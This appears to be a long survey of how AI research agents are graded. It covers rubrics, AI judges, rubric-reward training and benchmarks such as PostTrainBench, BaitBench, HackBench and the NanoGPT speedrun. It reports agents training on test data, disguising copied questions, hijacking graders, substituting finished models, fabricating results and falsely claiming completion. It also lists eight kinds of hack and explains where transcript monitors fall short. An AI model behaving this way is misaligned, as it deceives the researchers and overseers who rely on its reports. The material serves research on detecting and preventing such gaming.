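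Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 27.4 percent of 168 attempts. It got the numbers right in 45.8 percent of attempts, but two in five of those failed a blocker. The gap was wider for Gemini 4 Argon, which got the numbers right in 31.5 percent of attempts and passed in 8.3 percent. Checking only the numbers would have made its pass rate almost four times as high.

The physicists also studied why GPT-6 Astra's attempts failed. Reasoning that lacked rigor contributed to 48 percent of the failures, poor physical intuition to 34 percent and weak use of the literature to 27 percent. Gaps in physics knowledge were seldom the cause. In a typical lapse of rigor, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result, much as Claude Fable 5 had checked its experiments against an incomplete list.

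For 33 tasks, You and colleagues graded the rubric writers' own papers or manuscripts against the parts of the rubric that apply to a manuscript. The average score was 96.2 percent, which suggests that the rubric's conditions are achievable. However, researchers naturally write rubrics that fit their own papers, so an equally good paper that took a different approach might score lower.

*HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) used AI for more of the writing. It covers single-cell biology, which studies gene activity in individual cells. Language models extracted ten candidate findings from each of 22 papers in *Nature* and *Cell* and assembled code that might reproduce them. People ran the code and kept a finding only if the output matched the paper. Forty-one findings from 13 papers passed this check, and language models turned them into 50 open-ended questions, which people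 reviewed. An agent receives the dataset and a question, such as how certain signaling molecules change in aging muscle.

An AI judge splits the agent's answer and the published answer into individual facts and rates the overlap from 1 to 5. The top rating requires every published fact and no contradictions. Additional findings don't raise the rating, and they lower it only if they conflict with the published ones. The best agent averaged 2.58 with Claude Sonnet 4, which is now several generations old.

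Requiring reproducible code makes the answers more trustworthy but limits which questions can be included. Panigrahi and colleagues had to set aside findings that relied on some specialized tools, because the model writing the code had made up the tools' use or output. They put 12 such questions into a separate test.

| | *Into the Unknown* | *FrontierPhysics* | *HeurekaBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
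| Has anyone done the research? | No | Yes, the task's author | Yes, in a published paper |
| Who writes the conditions? | An AI drafts them, the scientist edits | The physicist who did the project | AI writes the expected answer, people check it |
| What do they cover? | Honesty, deliverables, scientific targets | Numbers, conduct, physics, manuscript | Facts in the final answer |
| What can they miss? | Merit that nobody specified in advance | Good approaches unlike the author's | How the agent reached its answer |

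### Can an AI judge apply the conditions?

Once a person has approved the conditions, an AI judge usually decides whether a submission meets them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Having the judge grade the same work several times and combining the results reduces noise, which varies between gradings, but not bias that affects every grading, such as a preference for long answers.

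Kim and colleagues tested how consistently two AI judges graded by having each grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5 percent of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7 percent. Under strict grading, a single changed item can reverse the overall grade. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual items, but its changes more often fell on items that decided the outcome. Kim and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge, ran it four times per submission and passed an item only if at least three runs passed it.

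GPT-6 Astra was therefore grading its own papers as well as its competitors', and it ranked first. Repeated grading would not remove any preference it had for its own work. You et al. found some evidence of such a preference in another model, Claude Opus 5.5. When it regraded *FrontierPhysics* attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol had judged, it agreed with almost all of Sol's decisions on GPT-6 Astra's attempts but was more lenient with models from its own family.

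To look for bias, Kim and colleagues asked the scientists to criticize anonymous papers by three of the agents, then compared the criticisms with the AI judge's verdicts. The rubrics covered all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its direction, and the judge's verdicts matched every one. The rubrics covered 94 percent of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists listed, and the verdicts matched 83 percent of those. For criticisms of scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 75 percent and agreement to 64 percent.

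Because the comparison started from criticisms, it mainly tested whether the judge overlooks faults. A judge that marked every item as failed would have done just as well, so the agreement is poor evidence that the judge would recognize a good paper.

In one disagreement about quality, a scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The rubric had two items on this subject, and the AI judge rated both highly because the paper compared its method with several others. The paper did make those comparisons, but they did not explain why the method took the form it did. Kim and colleagues leave judgements of this kind to experts.

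Panigrahi and colleagues also compared their AI judge's ratings of 25 answers with those of eleven biologists. For 23 of the answers, the judge's rating was within one point of the biologists' most common rating. Agreement within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale, but the judge ranked the answers in nearly the same order as the biologists did (rank correlation 0.93).

The most detailed measurement of agreement between graders comes from banking. For *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had two investment bankers independently judge 2,464 rubric items across 24 tasks, such as building a valuation model in a spreadsheet. The bankers agreed on 92.1 percent of the items. About two thirds of the items were met, and two people who each answered "met" at random that often would agree on about 55 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for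 this chance agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the bankers' kappa was 0.82. A senior reviewer then settled the final answers.

Four AI judges were wrong on 9.2 to 18.5 percent of the items. Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues designed themselves, was the most accurate. Error rates also varied widely with the kind of check.

| What the judge had to do | Items wrong, from best to worst judge |
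|---|---|
| Match a figure to the source data | 4.8% to 11.8% |
| Confirm that required sections and files exist | 4.9% to 13.6% |
| Recompute a figure | 7.0% to 19.3% |
| Trace a value from one file or sheet to another | 14.1% to 28.8% |
| Assess layout and visual style | 16.1% to 25.0% |

Checking a research paper's integrity is similar to tracing a value between files, because the judge has to follow a number from the manuscript to the code and the logs. The most common integrity failures in *Into the Unknown* call for this kind of check. GPT-6 Astra is newer than most of the models Dücker and colleagues tested, and it graded each paper four times, so its error rate may well be lower. Even so, the exact figure of 114 is less certain than the general finding that most of the papers were unreliable.

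A judge that works in one setting can also do badly in another. The judge Archipelago was wrong on 10.3 percent of banking items and 21.8 percent of items about personal tasks such as scheduling. It grades from extracted text and a record of changed files, which is often not enough to tell whether an agent sent a message. Another judge, Gandalf, runs in the same environment as the agent and can open the files and use the tools. Its error rate on the personal tasks was 5.3 percent. Neither test included scientific research.

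Under strict grading, even a small error rate can fail many correct papers. Suppose a paper must meet 30 conditions and an AI judge wrongly fails 3 percent of items (both numbers are invented). A perfect paper would then have only a 40 percent chance of passing. *FrontierPhysics* had a milder version of this problem. When the physicists reviewed GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts, they found that the graders had wrongly failed nine. Correcting these raised the number of passes from 25 to 34, so more than a quarter of the successful attempts had initially counted as failures. *FrontierPhysics* then repaired the faulty tasks and repeated the affected runs or grading.

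### Rubrics as a training reward

A rubric can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning when the work has no single right answer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics this way at Meta to train a model to write research plans. Only the plans were graded, so the model never had to run an experiment.

A language model read thousands of published papers and extracted a research goal and a list of requirements from each. A second model cut each list to its ten best items. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, wrote eight plans for each goal, and an unchanging copy of the same model graded them against the list. Training shifted the model toward plans that scored above the average for their goal. A model can usefully grade its own plans against a list because checking a plan is easier than writing a plan.

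Each item also had to satisfy seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and efficient. The reward was

reward = items satisfied / total items − penalty,

with a penalty of 1 for a plan over 750 words. A plan that satisfied seven of ten items in 900 words would get 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. Without a limit, the plans grew much longer, since a longer plan is likely to touch on more items.

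Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans that a model wrote before and after training for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70 percent of comparisons and gave them an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the earlier plans. They found the trained model's plans more thorough, but preferred the earlier ones for feasibility in 64 percent of comparisons and for clarity in 56 percent. The experts considered 84 percent of the rubric items at least necessary for a good plan, which is encouraging because no scientist had edited the rubric.

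In an experiment with a smaller model, training raised the share of satisfied items from 12.0 to 29.7 percent, according to a stronger AI judge. The share reached only 20.9 percent when training left out the paper-specific items, and 19.8 percent when it left out the general guidelines. The skills also carried over between fields, as a model trained on medical papers did 15 percent better than the untrained model on machine-learning goals.

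An AI jury's preferences agreed only weakly with the experts' (kappa 0.297). Part of the reason may be that judging which of two plans is better overall is more subjective than checking whether a spreadsheet contains a figure. The three experts assigned to each goal were unanimous on only 33 of the 100 goals. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study shows which plans experts preferred, but not whether those plans would lead to better research.

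### When the model learns to please the judge

After about 120 training steps, the grading model's scores for the plans kept rising, but a stronger model's scores did not. The plans had begun to include superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker model's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when training models to answer medical and scientific questions. On a medical test, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. They then left out a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric items at each step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. With about half the items left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 2 points higher on the medical test and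 7 points higher on the science test.

The change slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science test, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change, and the peak hardly moved. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more, but finding it requires a stronger judge. In this case the stronger judge cost 20 times as much to run, and for the most capable models one may not exist.

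Using a stronger judge during training removes much of the reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a model's newly satisfied rubric items that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent when the training judge was weak, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent when it was strong. The most common grading error was passing an item with two requirements when the answer met only one, which careful wording of the rubric could partly prevent.

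The strong judge could not correct faults in the rubric itself. Judges who had the medical rubrics preferred the model trained with this strong judge on 85.8 percent of questions, but the same kind of judges without the rubrics preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the decline occurred because the rubrics mostly rewarded content and rarely penalized mistakes. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 percent penalized errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Their evidence is a correlation, and they did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would have prevented the decline.

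Later work has concentrated on writing better rubrics. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an AI system gather evidence about each task before writing its rubric. A small model trained with these rubrics on 1,000 to 3,000 examples beat models trained on many more. If a question and its rubric come from the same part of a paper, a model can earn the reward by paraphrasing the question. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the question from the paper's goal and background and the rubric from its method and experiments. In its dataset, 3.7 percent of the criteria leaked into the question, compared with 11.9 to 34.1 percent in existing datasets. In three-way comparisons, models trained on its data won 58.1 percent of the time, against 28.2 percent for models trained on a widely used alternative.

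When the rubric is taken from the paper's method, a plan that solves the problem in a different way may fail rubric items that describe the original authors' choices. The model therefore learns to plan research much as those authors did.

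## How do research agents raise the score without doing the research?

A model that pads its research plans to please a weak AI judge can change only its own text. A research agent that runs code can often also raise its score without doing the research by changing the data it trains on, the evaluation or the record of what it did.

### Why the score and the goal come apart

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships in the economy tended to break down once governments used them for control. The general version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

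Some of this happens without any cheating. Suppose an electrolyte's simulated conductivity equals its real conductivity plus a simulation error, and that the two vary independently across the candidates, each following a bell curve. A mixture with an extreme score probably owes it partly to a favorable error. On average,

real advantage = simulated advantage × V(real) / (V(real) + V(error)),

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a mixture that scores 4 units above average is really only about 2 units better. If the error has four times the variance of the real values, the expected advantage falls to 0.8 units.

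An agent with enough access can also increase the error directly, for instance by altering the simulation. A hill-climbing loop keeps any change that raises the score, whether it is a shortcut like this or a better recipe, and the shortcut may take minutes while a real improvement takes days.

Human researchers have a similar problem called p-hacking. A researcher tries several analyses, perhaps dropping some data points or stopping the experiment early, and reports the one that reaches statistical significance. Many people who do this believe they are only cleaning up their data. A related fault in machine learning is leakage, where information about the test data reaches the model. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found leakage in winning competition entries and in published research across many fields. Agents can repeat these mistakes much faster because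 they can try hundreds of analyses overnight.

Reinforcement learning may make the problem worse. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as building data pipelines and searching logs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, hacked in 13.9 percent of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training, hacked in 0.6 percent. The gap was between 11.7 and 15.1 percentage points in all four families of tasks. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

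### Eight kinds of hack

In AutoBenchmark, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta sorted the hacks they observed in research agents' transcripts into eight kinds. The electrolyte examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of hack | What the agent does | What it might look like in the electrolyte task |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Submits made-up or duplicated results | A conductivity figure that no simulation produced |
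| Grader hijack | Changes the evaluation code or something it depends on | An altered program for calculating conductivity |
| Label leakage | Uses held-out data for training, selection or prediction | Predictions tuned on the 300 mixtures kept back |
| Omission | Leaves unfavorable results out of the total | A report on only the best of ten simulation runs |
| Synthetic substitution | Replaces the required data, model or test with an easier one | A cruder simulation than the agreed one |
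| Skipped work | Submits something trivial or recycled | The standard mixture under a new name |
| Overfitting | Relies on known properties of the test data | Predictions forced to match the test mixtures' known average |
| Measurement exploit | Takes advantage of what the scoring function happens to measure | A liquid whose conductivity the simulation overestimates |

The last two depend on the details of the task, while the other six can occur in almost any task. The eight also leave different evidence. New test data would expose most leakage and overfitting, but a hijacked grader could give a high score on new data too. Omission shows up only when someone compares the report with the logs.

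### PostTrainBench: breaking explicit rules

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent receives a small raw model, a target test such as school mathematics or programming, and ten hours on one graphics processor. It can search the web and choose its own data and training method. Four models and seven tests make 28 combinations.

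The agent may not train on the target's test data, change the evaluation code, or submit anything except a trained version of the model it received. Some tests require an OpenAI model for grading, and the agent may use its access to that model only for grading. An AI judge inspects the code and data afterwards. If it finds that a run used test data or a forbidden model, the run gets the score the original model had before the agent trained it.

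The best agent averaged 23.2 percent in the March paper and 27.9 percent in the later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, compared with 51.1 percent for the developers' own finished models. Agents sometimes beat those models on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Google model to 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67 percent. But the same agent repeatedly trained on this test's questions in other runs, so how far the 89 percent can be trusted depends partly on how reliably the judge catches contamination.

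When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, the judge flagged contamination 23 times across five of them. The most common violation was training on the test questions. Some agents copied questions into their scripts and labeled them as synthetic examples. Others studied the evaluation and wrote training data to match, in one case after identifying the individual questions the model had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied problems but left the problems otherwise identical, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide the copying. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own.

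The agents usually knew the rules. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it could not use OpenAI's models to generate training data. Around hour seven, after several failed attempts, it used them anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context. Some violations may have been honest mistakes, though they make the score just as useless. The evaluation questions for the function-calling test are stored online under the label "train", so an agent could easily mistake them for training data.

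Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score in March and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. Their results support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

According to Li, Jin and colleagues, the PostTrainBench team later re-audited its leaderboard and found that agents had built training data around test questions, trained on the output of outside models, and submitted finished models in place of the assigned ones. The team published a hardened version of the benchmark in July.

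Giving a flagged run the raw model's score cancels its gains, but may not discourage cheating if the score is also a training reward. Suppose that honest work earns 25 points, a contaminated run earns 60 and the raw model scores 10 (the numbers are invented). If the judge catches contamination with probability p, cheating earns

60 × (1 − p) + 10 × p

on average. This is more than 25 unless p is above 0.7. A reward well below the raw model's score would lower that threshold, but would also punish honest runs more severely when the judge is wrong.

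### BaitBench: shortcuts in the data

PostTrainBench's agents mostly cheated by using something they were told not to use. BaitBench hides the shortcut in the data the agent is supposed to model. In each task, the agent sees training data and a public test set, and tries to improve its score on that test set. Prasad and colleagues then score the final solution on a held-out set where the shortcut doesn't work.

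In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as a user or a device. The value to predict is

value = learnable signal + source's own offset + noise.

The offset is unrelated to the other measurements, so a model can learn it only from earlier rows from the same source. Because the same sources appear in the training data and the public test, averaging a source's earlier values predicts the public test very well. This advantage disappears on the held-out set, which contains only new sources. In a second task, the training data contains near-copies of the public test rows, with identical answers.

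In the third task, the labels are coin flips, so no legitimate method can beat 50 percent, and the agent should report that there is nothing to learn. But an agent can get a higher public score by trying many useless models and keeping the highest-scoring one, if the public test set is small. With the 20 public test rows of the smallest version, the best of 50 models that guess at random has about a 65 percent chance of reaching 75 percent accuracy. With the 20,000 public rows of the largest version, the best of the 50 would typically reach only about 51 percent.

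Two AI judges classified the runs of seven agents. On average, they found reward hacking in 57.1 percent of runs, with rates from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.5's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs with recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8 percent.

Hacking was most common with shared sources (82.5 percent) and near-copies (72.5 percent), and least common with coin-flip labels (16.3 percent). The overall rate fell from 70.7 percent with 100 rows to 47.9 percent with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes an honest solution easier to find. But the rate did not fall in the shared-source task, where the shortcut remained the easiest way to get a high score.

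In the coin-flip task, median accuracy dropped by 25 percentage points between the public and held-out scores for runs judged to be hacks, and by half a point for the rest. This doesn't independently confirm the verdicts, because the judges saw the held-out scores before deciding. A third judge, from an AI family that none of the agents belonged to, found a similar overall rate of hacks, 59.5 percent.

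In most of the runs where both judges found hacking, the agent showed some awareness of the shortcut. In 34.7 percent of its hacked runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its approach was valid, then submitted the solution anyway.

### The NanoGPT speedrun: gains that need a maintainer

BaitBench's designers knew the shortcut in advance, so they could build a test that exposed it. In real research, nobody has a list of the possible shortcuts beforehand. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Human contributors, with a little help from AI, cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

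METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, started six agents from a record training time of 85.56 seconds, set in March. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary from run to run, so METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. In those reruns, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8's final program was about 1.5 percent faster than the starting point, and GPT-5.5's about 1 percent, roughly as much as one or two typical human contributions.

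The agents did reduce the time, but the speedrun's maintainer did not consider all of their changes real improvements. Of the two agents' ten main changes, the maintainer called three good, four acceptable but less general, two brittle and one useless. One brittle change stopped training when the model first reached the target. The other froze part of the model once it was within about 0.001 of the target, which saved computation but depended on the exact target and would be of little use elsewhere. The best change, by GPT-5.5, reorganized how the program loads its data. The agent found it by measuring where the program spent its time.

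The maintainer would have accepted about 60 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, leaving gains of roughly 0.9 and 0.5 percent. This is one person's judgement, but the maintainer knows what has helped in the past and what tends to carry over to other models, which the timer doesn't measure.

METR calls the brittle changes a special case of reward hacking. The maintainer was less critical, saying that freezing parts of a model late in training is a reasonable technique, but that the agent had tuned it too closely to this contest.

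### Repairing the specification

#### Hidden test data

If the agent never has access to the test data, it can't train on them, and a gap between public and hidden scores reveals many shortcuts, as it clearly did in BaitBench. But a shortcut won't produce a gap if the hidden data have the same flaw as the public data. If BaitBench's held-out set had contained the same devices as the training set, the shortcut would have worked there too.

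Someone also has to collect the data, keep them secret and leave them out of training, where they might have been useful. Public tests such as those in PostTrainBench can't be hidden from an agent with internet access.

Hiding the grading criteria from agents may encourage hacking. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hacking rose sharply when a chain of tasks reached its fifth step, the first graded against criteria the agent couldn't access. The paper suggests that agents take more shortcuts when they can't verify their own work. This is plausible, but the five-step chain was also longer and harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hidden grading.

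#### Scoring outside the agent's workspace

METR let the agent edit one file in its speedrun task and protected the others. One protected program timed the run and checked that the model started untrained. The agent's code had to return the model's raw predictions, and another protected program calculated the accuracy from them. METR added these barriers after several rounds of watching agents cheat in earlier versions, which had given them more control.

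The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured the effect of a similar set of changes. Its graders already ran outside the workspace, but the ordinary version, like many public benchmarks, left some task files and checking scripts where the agent could read or alter them. The hardened version protected those files, restricted access to others, randomized intermediate results and verified each step. Hacking fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate on the tasks fell by 0.4 points, which is within the noise. The changes were tested together, so it is unclear which mattered most. The 6.5 percent is an average over models that are now several generations old.

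Designers can miss ways to pass a check without doing the task, and *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a way to automate the search for these gaps. One AI agent tries to find a gap, a second repairs it, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes, since a repair that blocks cheating might also reject honest work. Each additional round uses more computing, and failing to find a gap doesn't prove that none remain.

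Protected scoring also can't detect a brittle method. METR's timer was accurate when it recorded the speedups that the maintainer rejected.

#### Fresh data and recent problems

METR first started its agents from a speedrun record set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named, from memory, changes that human contributors had made after that record. METR excluded these runs from its results and started again from the March 2026 record. None of the models it questioned could name anything later than that record.

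As with the research environments built from recent papers, designers have to keep replacing such problems as new models appear. METR points out that a recent starting point has another drawback, because other agents have already contributed to it and may have used up the improvements that are easiest for agents to find.

#### Explicit prohibitions

Rules against cheating take almost no effort to write and may reduce it. When Prasad and colleagues removed four prohibitions from PostTrainBench's instructions, including the one on training with test data, the agent cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four under the original rules. The difference is large but only suggestive, because the runs also differed in length and in the model being trained.

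Rules worked less well in BaitBench. In half of the runs, the instructions warned against leakage, duplicates and shared sources. The hacking rate was 54.0 percent with these warnings and 60.2 percent without them. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1 to 59.4 percent.

Downloading test answers is a distinct act that an agent can recognize and avoid. A shortcut in the data is harder to avoid, because the agent has to notice that an ordinary modeling choice breaks the rule and then give up a better score. This may explain why prohibitions helped more in PostTrainBench. However, no list of forbidden acts can be complete, and an agent may lose track of the list during a long run.

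Asking agents to keep better records has not reliably reduced cheating. In an early trial on PostTrainBench, telling agents to log every experiment reduced cheating from two of three runs to none. Prasad and colleagues then tried a stronger version in BaitBench, where the agent also had to judge each experiment's validity as it logged it. Agents cheated in 56.3 percent of those runs, compared with 55.6 percent of runs without the extra step.

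#### Transcript audits

Reading the record of an agent's attempt can reveal a hack that doesn't show in the score. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* requires a transcript for every passing attempt at its public benchmark of computer tasks. An attempt that involved reward hacking, such as finding the solution online, gets zero.

Transcripts are usually far too long for people to read, so the auditor has to be another AI system. Li, Jin and colleagues built HackBench to test how well this works. It contains 169 transcripts of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks, one of them based on Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. An AI monitor reads each transcript and must identify exactly which commands are part of a hack. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack.

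Precision is the share of flagged commands that really were hacks, and recall is the share of hacks that the monitor flagged. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a transcript has one hacked command, and the monitor flags it along with one legitimate command. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. A monitor that flags everything also has a recall of 1, but its precision is very low, so its F1 is close to zero.

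The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, averaged 64.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Six of the eight monitors scored below 53, and the weakest, GLM-5.2, scored 32.3. Claude Opus 5's average recall was 72.6 percent, so it found most of the hacked commands in a typical transcript, but it also flagged some that were not hacks. Finding the right part of the transcript may be enough for someone deciding whether to trust a result, because they can then read the surrounding commands.

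Most of the hacks in HackBench are artificial. In preliminary experiments, agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it, and when they did, they used only a few kinds of hack. Li, Jin and colleagues therefore had GLM-5.2 insert hacks into 128 transcripts and adjust the later output to fit. Only 41 transcripts contain natural hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol found the candidates for these, so the benchmark is missing any natural hack that it could not recognize. An inserted hack might be easier to find than a natural one if it looks out of place, or harder if the agent's reasoning gives no hint of it. HackBench's overall scores therefore may not predict how well monitors would do on ordinary research runs.

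Every transcript in HackBench also contains a hack, so the scores don't show how often a monitor would flag a run without one. This matters when hacks are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of 1,000 runs contain a hack, and that a monitor catches 80 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the other runs. It would correctly flag 24 runs and wrongly flag about 49. A person would have to review about 73 runs, two thirds of which contain no hack.

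### Where a hack ends and a clever method begins

Terminal-Bench defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole to complete a task without showing the ability the task was meant to measure. This definition works well when an agent copies a solution from the internet. It is harder to apply in research, where the goal is often to find an unexpected route to a result. A plain-language summary of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes a shortcut as "a legitimate move the rules of the game allow", although some of the hacks the benchmark counts involve rewriting the check.

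The difficulty of recognizing a real advance depends on how closely the score matches the goal. When AlphaEvolve looked for a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, any correct procedure that did so was a success, however strange. A strange way to train a language model faster might be a discovery, or it might work only under the conditions of one contest, and the training time alone doesn't show which. Testing the method with a different target or a larger model would help distinguish the two. Such tests can still miss a trick, because choosing the most common answer, which Anthropic's agents found worked in their mathematics data, also worked on new competitions.

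BaitBench's judges could count a solution as reward hacking even if the agent had reached it through ordinary optimization, without knowing about the shortcut. This is sensible for anyone who wants to use the result, because an accidental shortcut fails on new data just like a deliberate one. But the 57.1 percent doesn't measure how often agents were dishonest. Intent matters when deciding whether to trust an agent's other work, and disguising copied test questions is much stronger grounds for distrust than misreading a dataset's label.

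BaitBench's shared-source task also shows that whether a method is good can depend on a fact outside the data. Suppose the rows come from a company's machines. Averaging each machine's past readings is a good method if the company wants predictions for machines it already owns, but those averages are useless for machines it has yet to buy. The training data and the public score are the same in both cases, so the specification has to make clear which machines the predictions are for.

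## How often do agents report work they did not do, and can it be caught?

An agent that takes a shortcut may still describe it truthfully. In a hypothetical example, an agent reports that a new electrolyte has a conductivity of 12.4 units, when the target was 12. It is reward hacking if the agent tampered with the simulation and the program did return 12.4. It is an honest error if the agent entered the wrong salt concentration by mistake and reported what the program returned, because the result is wrong but the report matches the logs. It is fabrication if no simulation ran or the log shows 10.9, because the report is then false and misleads the reader, whether or not a score was at stake.

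Some cases are harder to classify, such as when an agent carelessly copies 12.4 from the log entry for a different mixture. The report still contradicts the record. Better record-keeping could prevent this mistake, but it would do little to stop an agent that makes numbers up.

### Why asking for a finished paper invites fabrication

Many specifications for research agents require a finished paper with a table of results, even if an experiment crashes. A language model can invent a plausible table in seconds, while repairing the experiment may take hours. Someone who reads only the paper can't tell invented results from real ones unless the invented values are implausible.

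Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 open-ended tasks from machine-learning workshops for *MLR-Bench*, an early benchmark, and used ten of them to test the experimental work of Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten tasks, the agent reported results that came from synthetic or placeholder data. The logs of one case show that the experiment failed to run and the agent generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure. It kept doing this even when instructed not to fabricate results. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to value output that looks complete.

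Human reviewers caught some of the false results because the numbers made no sense. In one paper, random sampling scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. An AI judge that could also inspect the code and logs caught more. An agent that knew better what realistic results look like might have fooled the human reviewers entirely.

The benchmark's 80 percent figure is now weak evidence about current agents. The model tested is several generations old, and the figure comes from eight cases out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate from about 44 to 97 percent.

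### The same papers with and without their code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a larger study, compared the two kinds of review. In its setup, ResearchArena, three agents each worked on 13 computer-science topics, three times per topic. Each time, the agent chose an idea, planned and ran the experiments, and wrote a paper, for a total of 117 papers.

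An AI reviewer first graded the manuscripts without the code or logs. Papers by Claude Code, now running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45 out of 10, between the averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human submissions to a leading conference. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.86 for Kimi Code's and 0.42 for Codex's. These drops don't isolate the effect of seeing the files, because the reviewers also changed. Some reviewers were much stricter than others, with Codex giving the 117 papers an average of 2.9 and Kimi Code giving them 5.7.

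The researchers' own inspection is better evidence. Two of them compared each paper with its files and looked for fabricated results (the first two rows of the table), underpowered experiments, and mismatches between the plan and what the agent did.

| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings contradict the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
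| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan and execution do not match | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Only the first two rows necessarily involve a false report. Researchers can truthfully describe a study that used one small dataset, and skipping a planned experiment is misleading only if the paper implies that the experiment was run.

The cases in the first row vary widely in severity. The program behind one Kimi Code paper, on adapting image models to new data, contained prewritten benchmark results and produced each "run" by adding random variation to them. A Claude Code paper on compilers claimed to cover 87 test programs, but the files supported only 20. Codex had few mismatches partly because it attempted less. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often described its papers as pilot studies.

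The reviewer that read only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers half a point above Codex's, although Claude Code's papers contradicted their files six times as often. When reviewers also had the files, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading venue.

### Saying the work is finished

An agent can also make a false report simply by saying that an unfinished task is done. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 97 scientific tasks with fixed data and a list of required deliverables. In one task, the agent must outline a closing wound in 18 microscope images, calculate how quickly the cells migrated, and submit a script, two tables, two plots and a report. The best systems fully completed only 20 of the 97 tasks, although the highest average score was 87.9 out of 100.

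Ten of the models used the same agent software, which gave 970 comparable runs. Of the 849 runs that failed, 641 (75.5 percent) ended with a message claiming completion, as did about 109 (90.1 percent) of the 121 that passed. Only 15 percent of the roughly 750 runs that ended with this claim had passed, compared with 12 percent of all runs, so the claim was almost no help in identifying successful runs.

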